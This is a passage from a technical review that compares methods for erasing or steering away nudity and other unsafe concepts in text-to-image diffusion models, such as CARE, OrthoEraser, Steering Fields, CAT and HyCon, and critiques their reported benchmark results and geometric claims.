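This supports the theory less strongly than it first appears, because the neighbours of "dog" are "puppy", "labrador", "husky", "beagle" and "retriever", which are all dogs. A model that has lost the concept shouldn't be able to draw a labrador, so STEREO's 1.8% largely reflects successful erasure. The same problem affects "horse", whose neighbours include mares and foals, and "cat", whose neighbours include kittens. Donkeys and zebras are fairer neighbours, and they cover 41% and 30% of the horse vectors. Recomputing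 κ̂ and the damage with only such neighbours would show how much of the pattern remains.

The value of κ̂ also depends on the step and the model. For "castle", it is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. In the larger model SDXL, it is 0.72. Wang and colleagues rely on the order of the concepts rather than the values themselves, because the order is more stable.

The experiments covered objects, not nudity, styles or people. The only body part with an estimated κ̂ was the eye, which scored 0.97, but its neighbours were "eyeball", "eyelid", "iris" and "pupil". Applying the method to nudity would raise the same difficulty as the labradors, because someone must first decide whether a marble nude is a neighbour of nudity or an example of it.

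### Correcting the direction with concepts to keep

Several methods try to reduce the damage by choosing a better direction. AdaVD, which failed on nudity in Moon and colleagues' tests, provides the starting point. It works on the value vectors in cross-attention. If v is the value for a word in the user's prompt and t is the value for the target concept, AdaVD computes

v − δ·(t·v / t·t)·t

This is an ordinary projection with a gate δ, which depends on the cosine similarity between v and t and stays close to zero when that similarity is low. The gate protects unrelated prompts, but prompts similar to t pass it and lose everything they share with t.

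Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, keep this formula and the gate but replace t in the projection with a corrected direction d. Their method, CARE (unrelated to ReCARE), records the values of a few concepts to keep, usually six, as the rows of a matrix B. With M kept concepts and a positive setting λ, the direction is

d = (BᵀB/M + λI)⁻¹ t

The inverse shrinks t in the directions where the kept concepts have large values. When λ is large, this correction is negligible and the method becomes AdaVD. As λ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t outside the subspace of the kept concepts.

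In the earlier example, the difference between nude and clothed was t = (3, 4), where the second number is skin. If the kept concepts vary only in skin, with a mean square of 3.5, and λ = 0.5, then the matrix to invert has 0.5 and 4 on its diagonal, so d = (3/0.5, 4/4) = (6, 1). The cosine between d and skin is 0.16, compared with 0.8 for t, so projecting out d removes 3% of the squared length of skin instead of 64%. Projecting d out of t leaves (−0.57, 3.41). The part specific to nudity falls from 3 to slightly below zero, while 85% of the skin remains. Specifying which skin to keep has much the same effect as using swimwear in the prompt pairs.

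AdaVD, with its gate fully open, would remove all of t, while CARE is designed to leave the shared part in place. As in the violence example, CARE's erasure is weaker only if the model responds to what is left. Here, that would mean skin alone is enough to produce nudity in some prompts.

For faces and styles, the results favour real separation. The table shows the CLIP score for the erased concept, where lower is better, followed by FID for one concept that should stay the same:

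| Erased / preserved | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Snoopy / Mickey Mouse | 20.28 / 5.72 | 19.42 / 4.43 |
| Van Gogh / Caravaggio | 24.87 / 6.84 | 23.63 / 4.80 |
| Bruce Lee / Tom Cruise | 20.67 / 13.11 | 18.42 / 5.89 |
| Melania Trump / Anne Hathaway | 23.28 / 6.52 | 21.90 / 6.85 |

In the first three rows, CARE removes more of the target and damages the other concept less. Weaker erasure could explain the lower damage, but not the target's lower CLIP scores. The raw direction must therefore have contained harmless structure, such as features most faces share, that didn't have to be removed to erase the target. But when Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE removed less of Mickey than AdaVD did, leaving a score of 22.55 compared with 19.93.

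Too much protection prevents nearly all of the erasure. For Bruce Lee, the CLIP score was 17.19 at λ = 0.2 but 30.01 at λ = 0.1, close to the unedited model's 30.77. The same jump occurred for Melania Trump. The effect of λ changes abruptly between these two values, although Upman and colleagues describe it as a dial between erasing and preserving.

The choice of concepts to keep matters even more for nudity. CARE worked best when the kept set contained people who did not overlap with the target. When the target was Bruce Lee and the kept concepts were closely related to him, the CLIP score rose to 22.88 and Tom Cruise images were damaged more, with FID rising from 6.53 to 9.98. Swimwear, life drawing and medical images are closely related to nudity, so CARE may perform worst on the content that most needs protection. Upman and colleagues tested characters, styles and celebrities, but not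 nudity.

### Protecting features found by the method itself

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, tested a method on nudity that doesn't require anyone to list the concepts to keep. The method looks for those concepts among the features of a sparse autoencoder. It first selects the features that respond much more strongly to unsafe prompts than to safe ones. It then subtracts their contribution from the activation, runs the result through the autoencoder again, and checks which other features changed most. It treats these "coupled" features as harmless content to protect.

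If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit directions spanning the coupled features, and d is the combined direction of the active unsafe features, the method subtracts a multiple of

d* = (I − QQᵀ)d

With d = (3, 4) and skin as the only protected direction, d* is (3, 0), and skin is unchanged. As with CARE, the part of the target shared with skin remains. The method risks treating a feature as harmless only because it was left off the unsafe list. A feature for "topless" that narrowly misses the list is likely to be strongly coupled to the listed features, so the method would protect it.

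OrthoEraser reduced NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts from 646 to 5, the lowest total in the comparison. Shi and colleagues report the counts by body part, so we can apply a version of the check by Chen, Chen and colleagues. In this table, "explicit" covers female breasts, genitals and buttocks, and "other" covers feet, bellies, armpits and male chests. SNCE is the method by He and colleagues that subtracts a few autoencoder features.

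| | Explicit | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 258 | 388 |
| UCE | 56 (−78%) | 130 (−66%) |
| ESD | 25 (−90%) | 96 (−75%) |
| SPM | 18 (−93%) | 38 (−90%) |
| SNCE | 4 (−98%) | 13 (−97%) |
| OrthoEraser | 4 (−98%) | 1 (−99.7%) |

OrthoEraser has 12 fewer detections than SNCE, and the whole difference is in the second column. It removed bare feet, bellies, armpits and male chests slightly more thoroughly than explicit nudity. This is partly because it dressed figures that had been nude, but some of the 388 detections presumably came from people in sleeveless tops or sandals, and a precise edit would have left those people unchanged. On this evidence, the method did not separate nudity from skin.

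Shi and colleagues support the opposite conclusion with results on everyday captions. With their method, the CLIP score fell only from 31.34 to 31.33, and FID was 1.15, compared with 16.64 for SNCE. The two FID values were probably measured against different images. Shi and colleagues describe theirs as a shift from the original model's pictures. The SNCE value is about what the unedited model scored in Kim and Ghadiyaram's tests, so it seems to be a distance from real photographs.

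Even if 1.15 is a fair measure of damage, everyday captions are an easy test for this method because most of them activate none of the unsafe features, so d is zero and the edit does nothing. A harder test would use prompts that probably activate those features without asking for sexual content, such as swimmers, life drawings and anatomical plates, with people of different builds and skin tones. If these images were still correct at the strength that removes explicit nudity, the method would have separated the unsafe direction from the harmless attributes.

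## Are concepts curved, or do their directions change as the image forms?

CARE and OrthoEraser look for a better direction to remove, but no direction will be good enough if concepts can't be described by a fixed set of directions. Researchers who hold this view mean different things by it.

One claim is that a concept's direction depends on the denoising step. Nudity, for example, may depend mostly on a figure's outline in early steps and on skin texture in later ones. A second claim is that the direction also depends on the image, so a painting and a photograph need different directions at the same step. The strongest claim is that the concept is a curved set, like the hoop on the floor, so the average of two points on the curve can fall off it. On a hoop of radius 1, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre and may not correspond to a sensible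 picture.

If a concept is curved, its direction must depend on the image, because the direction along a curve changes from point to point. But a direction that depends on the image doesn't imply a curve, because a concept with two unrelated forms, each a straight line, also needs different directions for different images.

### A direction that rotates

Suppose a concept's direction turns by 90 degrees in a plane over four denoising steps:

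| Step | Direction | Length left after projecting out the average direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 71% |
| 2 | (0.87, 0.5) | 26% |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.87) | 26% |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 71% |

The concept has one dimension at each step. But pooling the four vectors and applying SVD without centring gives two singular directions, which account for 72% and 28% of the total, so a 95% threshold gives a rank of two.

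The average direction is (0.71, 0.71). Projecting it out at every step works fairly well in the middle steps and badly near the start and end. Projecting out the whole plane removes the concept completely, but at each step it also removes a second direction that is unrelated to the concept at that step. An edit that follows the rotation removes the concept just as completely and keeps the unrelated direction. A single projection built into the weights can't follow the rotation, because the weights are the same at every step.

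The arithmetic would be the same if the four rows were four images at the same step. A timetable of directions would then be useless, and the program would have to choose a direction based on the current image.

### Do directions change between steps?

Many methods allow a concept's direction to change as the image forms, but this doesn't show that it has to change. Gaintseva and colleagues compute a vector for every layer and step, and *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) fits a separate linear classifier for each layer and step. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) uses two sets of constant vectors, one for the early half of the noise levels and one for the late half.

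Other methods keep the direction fixed. *SHIFT* reuses the directions from the first step. Xu and colleagues steer by adding the same feature direction at every step, scaled to the typical length of the activations at that step.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the options more directly by steering pictures toward a new prompt with several kinds of autoencoder, some with separate features for each step and some with features shared across steps. It compares the methods at strengths where they change the picture by the same amount on LPIPS, and measures how much closer each brings the picture to the new prompt in CLIP's space. Most differences between methods were too small to distinguish from zero. The one clear difference appeared at the larger of two LPIPS distances, where the paper's own autoencoder, which models how activations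 develop over the steps, beat one with shared features. If directions turned sharply during denoising, the shared features should have done clearly worse more often, unless they compensated by combining differently at each step.

The failure of CASE's single-step subspace points the other way. A rotating direction would explain it, but so would a badly chosen step.

### Steering Fields

Facchiano and colleagues make the fullest case for directions that depend on both the step and the image. Their method, Steering Fields, works on the velocity that a flow model such as FLUX predicts. At the current latent, the program computes three velocities: v_src for the user's prompt, v_tar for what should appear, such as clothing, and v_away for what should not, such as nudity. It then finds the velocity v that minimises

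‖v − v_src‖² + μ‖v − v_tar‖² − λ‖v − v_away‖²

The first term keeps the result close to what the user requested, the μ term pulls it toward clothing, and the λ term pushes it away from nudity. Setting the gradient to zero gives

v* = (v_src + μv_tar − λv_away) / (1 + μ − λ)

provided that 1 + μ − λ is positive. For nudity on FLUX, μ and λ are both 0.3, so the denominator is 1 and the formula becomes

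v* = v_src + 0.3(v_tar − v_away)

This is ordinary steering with a contrastive difference, except that the program recomputes the difference at every step from the current latent. If the difference were the same everywhere, the method would just add a constant vector. Safe Latent Diffusion also recomputes its guidance as the image forms, so adaptive steering itself isn't new.

The program computes v_tar and v_away from the average text embeddings of 50 clothed and 50 nude prompts, which stay the same for every image. The difference between the two averages is therefore fixed, but the network turns it into a different direction in its output for each latent. The same concept can thus have a single direction in the text embeddings while its direction in the output changes.

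A changing direction in the velocity would also be expected for even the simplest concept, because the velocity has separate numbers for each position in the latent. For example, dressing a figure on the left changes different numbers from dressing a figure on the right.

The table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity on two stress tests, and the FID on everyday captions. EraseAnything is an erasure method for flow models.

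| | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited FLUX | 70.67% | 55.67% | 0.00 |
| UCE | 72.25% | 56.13% | 38.31 |
| EraseAnything | 62.98% | 38.92% | 28.54 |
| ESD | 41.93% | 30.97% | 47.62 |
| Best constant vector | 41.77% | – | 40.57 |
| Steering Fields | 37.32% | 24.43% | 34.16 |

Steering Fields left the least nudity on both tests, though more than a third of the Ring-A-Bell images still contained some. Its lead over ESD on Ring-A-Bell is small, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly, but ESD did more damage. On two violence benchmarks, Steering Fields had the lowest scores of the methods compared, but also the highest (worst) FID, 48.77.

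The most relevant comparison, between Steering Fields and a constant vector, appears only in an appendix. Facchiano and colleagues computed constant vectors from the same 50 prompt pairs at two layers of FLUX and tried six strengths for each. The highest strength worked best, and the rate was still falling quickly, from 48.26% at strength 6 to 41.77% at strength 7. A strength of 8 might have matched the 37.32% of Steering Fields.

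But it would probably have done more damage. The constant vectors had a higher FID than Steering Fields at every strength. At the weakest strength, their FID was 35.66 and nudity remained in 65.03% of images, so Steering Fields removed far more nudity than these vectors did at similar damage.

That doesn't show that adaptivity was the reason, because the methods also differ in other ways. The constant vectors act on activations, whereas Steering Fields act on the velocity and run the network three times per step instead of once. To isolate adaptivity, a test would have to apply both versions in the same place, but recompute the direction in one and freeze it in the other.

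### A learned map in place of a vector

Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), a method by Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), replaces the steering vector with a small neural network. It averages a layer's activations over all positions to get z̄, then adds the same shift at every position:

z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

Here T is the learned map, α is the strength, and C is a gate that equals 1 when z̄ looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried three gates: a box around the unsafe activations, an ellipsoid around them, and a classifier that compares them with safe ones. They trained the map on pairs of similar safe and unsafe prompts to minimise

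‖z_s − T(z_u)‖ + λ‖z_s − T(z_s)‖

where z_s and z_u are the activations for the two prompts in a pair. The first term moves unsafe activations onto safe ones, and the second penalises any change to activations that are already safe.

To show why a nonlinear map might be necessary, Chrabąszcz and colleagues made up sets of points in a plane. In one set, the unsafe points form a crescent, and in another, four clusters have to move in conflicting directions. The network handled both, but a constant vector could not. In a third set, the unsafe points form a horizontal oval and the safe points form a vertical oval with the same centre. The two ovals have the same mean, so adding the difference between their means does nothing. Linear-ACT, a method that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, squashed the oval into a strip. The researchers treat this as a case for nonlinearity, but rotating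 an oval by 90 degrees is linear, so an unrestricted linear map could do it. These shapes also don't come from an image generator.

They then tested real activations in Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and Infinity, which generates images piece by piece. The table gives the share of images that an automated judge classified as unsafe, followed by the CLIP score on everyday captions. "Linear map" means an unrestricted linear map.

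| | Z-Image | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.9% / 0.35 | 31.7% / 0.33 |
| Constant vector | 10.9% / 0.34 | 12.2% / 0.32 |
| Constant vector with a gate | 9.6% / 0.34 | 13.5% / 0.32 |
| Linear-ACT with a gate | 2.6% / 0.22 | 2.6% / 0.16 |
| Linear map | 6.1% / 0.25 | 5.7% / 0.10 |
| Nonlinear map, no penalty or gate | 1.7% / 0.33 | 2.6% / 0.08 |
| Nonlinear map with penalty | 7.0% / 0.33 | 4.8% / 0.32 |

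The last row includes a gate on Infinity but not on Z-Image. Both linear maps removed unsafe content largely by ruining the pictures, while the nonlinear map with the penalty kept them mostly intact. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that safety in image generators is too geometrically complex for a single linear direction to capture.

On Infinity, their own results suggest another explanation. Without the penalty or a gate, the nonlinear map ruined the pictures just as the linear ones did. Protecting safe content made the difference there, but the obvious comparison, a linear map trained with the same penalty, is missing. The Infinity result is also sensitive to λ. With the same gate and strength, the share of unsafe images was 4.8% at λ = 0.5 but about 24% at λ = 0.25 or 0.75.

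The results on Z-Image support the nonlinear map better. Without any gate or penalty, the map left only 1.7% of images unsafe and hardly lowered the CLIP score. But this was at α = 1, the highest strength tried, and the constant vector was still improving there. Its share of unsafe images had fallen from 17.8% at α = 0.75 to 10.9% at α = 1 with no change in the CLIP score, so it may have improved further at a higher strength.

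The test set was also small, with only 230 unsafe prompts. The gap on Z-Image between 9.6% for the gated constant vector and 7.0% for the penalised map is therefore six images. The penalised map was also chosen from 48 combinations of settings on each model, compared with 16 for the constant vector, so it had more chances to do well by luck.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues repeated the experiment with sexual content alone, since a narrower concept might be closer to one direction. On Z-Image, 7.32% of images remained unsafe with the constant vector and 4.68% with CAT. These percentages fit a test set of about 41 prompts, so the difference is roughly one image. On Infinity, CAT reduced the share of unsafe images from 19.51% to 9.76%, but the CLIP score also fell, from 0.32 to 0.22. Neither result is good evidence that sexual content has a curved boundary.

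On Z-Image, applying the penalised map only in the text encoder left 2.17% of images unsafe. Applying it only in the part of the model that forms the image left 35.65% unsafe, slightly more than with no edit. The text encoder's output stays the same throughout denoising, so the edit's success on this model can't depend on a direction that changes from step to step.

### Steering in hyperbolic space

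*Not All Latent Spaces Are Flat* (Briglia, Facchiano and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyCon, a method that steers prompts in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A family tree fits well there because its number of branches also grows exponentially. General concepts, such as "animal", should lie near the centre and specific ones, such as "golden retriever", farther out.

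HyCon encodes prompts with and without nudity using HyCoCLIP, a text encoder trained to use hyperbolic space, and finds the centre of each group. The direction from the centre of the prompts with nudity to the centre of those without is valid only at its starting point. To use it on a new prompt, HyCon carries it along the shortest path to that prompt, an operation called parallel transport, and then moves the prompt in the transported direction. An adapter translates the new point into the CLIP embedding that the image generator takes as input.

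Briglia and colleagues compared HyCon with an ordinary steering vector on Ring-A-Bell. Each cell gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged, followed by the share that GPT-4o flagged.

| | Unedited | Ordinary vector | HyCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69.62% / 49.37% | 30.51% / 19.68% | 26.58% / 17.72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 67.09% / 29.11% | 31.65% / 25.32% | 27.85% / 15.19% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 50.63% / 32.91% | 7.59% / 12.66% | 6.33% / 5.06% |
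| FLUX | 82.28% / 53.16% | 27.85% / 46.84% | 31.65% / 13.92% |

By NudeNet's count, HyCon was slightly better on three models and slightly worse on FLUX. The benchmark has 79 prompts, so if each produced one image, each difference is one to three images. When GPT-4o was the judge, HyCon did better on all four models, by a wide margin on FLUX. The NudeNet and GPT-4o results for the ordinary vector on FLUX differ so much that someone should look at the images before drawing a conclusion.

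Much of the drop from the unedited models may come from weakening a second text encoder, T5, rather than from geometry. Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 and FLUX also use T5 to encode the prompt. Because T5 has no hyperbolic version, Briglia and colleagues reduce its influence to a quarter. In a test that varied only this setting, the reduction lowered the nudity rate from about 34% to about 10%.

It is also doubtful whether HyCoCLIP uses its curvature. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, measured how far from the centre three families of hyperbolic models place their embeddings. Curvature stretches distances by a factor of u/asinh(u), where u = √c·ρ, c is the curvature and ρ is the embedding's length. This factor is close to 1 when u is small and reaches 1.1 at about u = 0.84. For images in the released HyCoCLIP models, u never exceeded 0.206, a stretch of less than 1%,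 so the space these models use is almost flat in practice.

HyCon does push prompts beyond this region, moving them by 3 units when a typical HyCoCLIP embedding lies only about 0.6 from the centre at the released curvature of 0.1. Curvature matters more after a move that large, but the audited embeddings don't extend that far, so there is little reason to think that training made the curvature there meaningful. HyCoCLIP is also separate from the image generator, so even a large advantage for HyCon would be evidence of a useful way to edit prompts, but would provide little evidence about the shape of FLUX's representation of nudity.

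### How a flexible edit can win on a straight concept

Those who defend fixed directions can reply that flexible edits win because they act selectively. A constant vector pushes every image equally hard, whether or not the image needs it. In this example, nudity is exactly one direction, the first coordinate:

| | Before | After subtracting the average difference, (2, 0) | After a flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
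| Clothed | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Partly nude | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Nude | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The constant vector damages the clothed picture, overshoots on the partly nude one and leaves a third of the nudity in the last. The flexible map handles all three correctly, yet it only moves points along one axis, as a projection would. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* similarly describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. The gates in *SHIFT* also change the strength of the program's push but not its direction.

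The Infinity results fit this reply, since the nonlinear map kept pictures intact only when something protected safe content. The gated constant vector results fit it less well, because gates helped little on Z-Image and not at all on Infinity. But the constant vector barely lowered the CLIP score even without a gate, so a gate had little damage to prevent. A gate that only switches the push on or off also can't correct its size.

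### Separating direction from amount

As a first check that requires no new images, a researcher could run CAT's trained map on new unsafe prompts, record the shifts T(z̄) − z̄ at one layer and apply SVD without centring. In the table above, the shifts are (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (−3, 0), so their rank is one. If real shifts were also nearly parallel, the map would be adjusting only the size of the shift. If they pointed in many directions, some of the variation could still be irrelevant to safety. To test this, the researcher could replace each shift with its component along the average shift and see whether the edit still worked.

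The same idea extends to a series of edits at one layer, each with one more kind of freedom:

| What the edit can adapt | What an improvement over the previous row would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | – |
| The amount, for each image | The edit benefits from acting selectively |
| Also the direction, for each step | The direction changes during denoising |
| Also the direction, for each image | The concept has several forms or is curved |

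As in a rank sweep, the researcher would use new prompts and compare edits that do equal damage to harmless images. The researcher should also test strengths past the point where results stop improving. The tests of constant vectors on FLUX and Z-Image did not reach that point.

An improvement in the last row could mean either that the concept is curved or that it has several separate straight forms. Nonlinear probes can't distinguish the two, since they succeed in both cases. A better test would use pictures that change gradually, for example from fully dressed to nude in ten stages, and compute the direction from each stage to the next. If the concept is curved, the direction should turn a little at each stage, in the same way for different people and settings. If it has separate forms, the direction should take one of a few values, depending on which form the picture shows.
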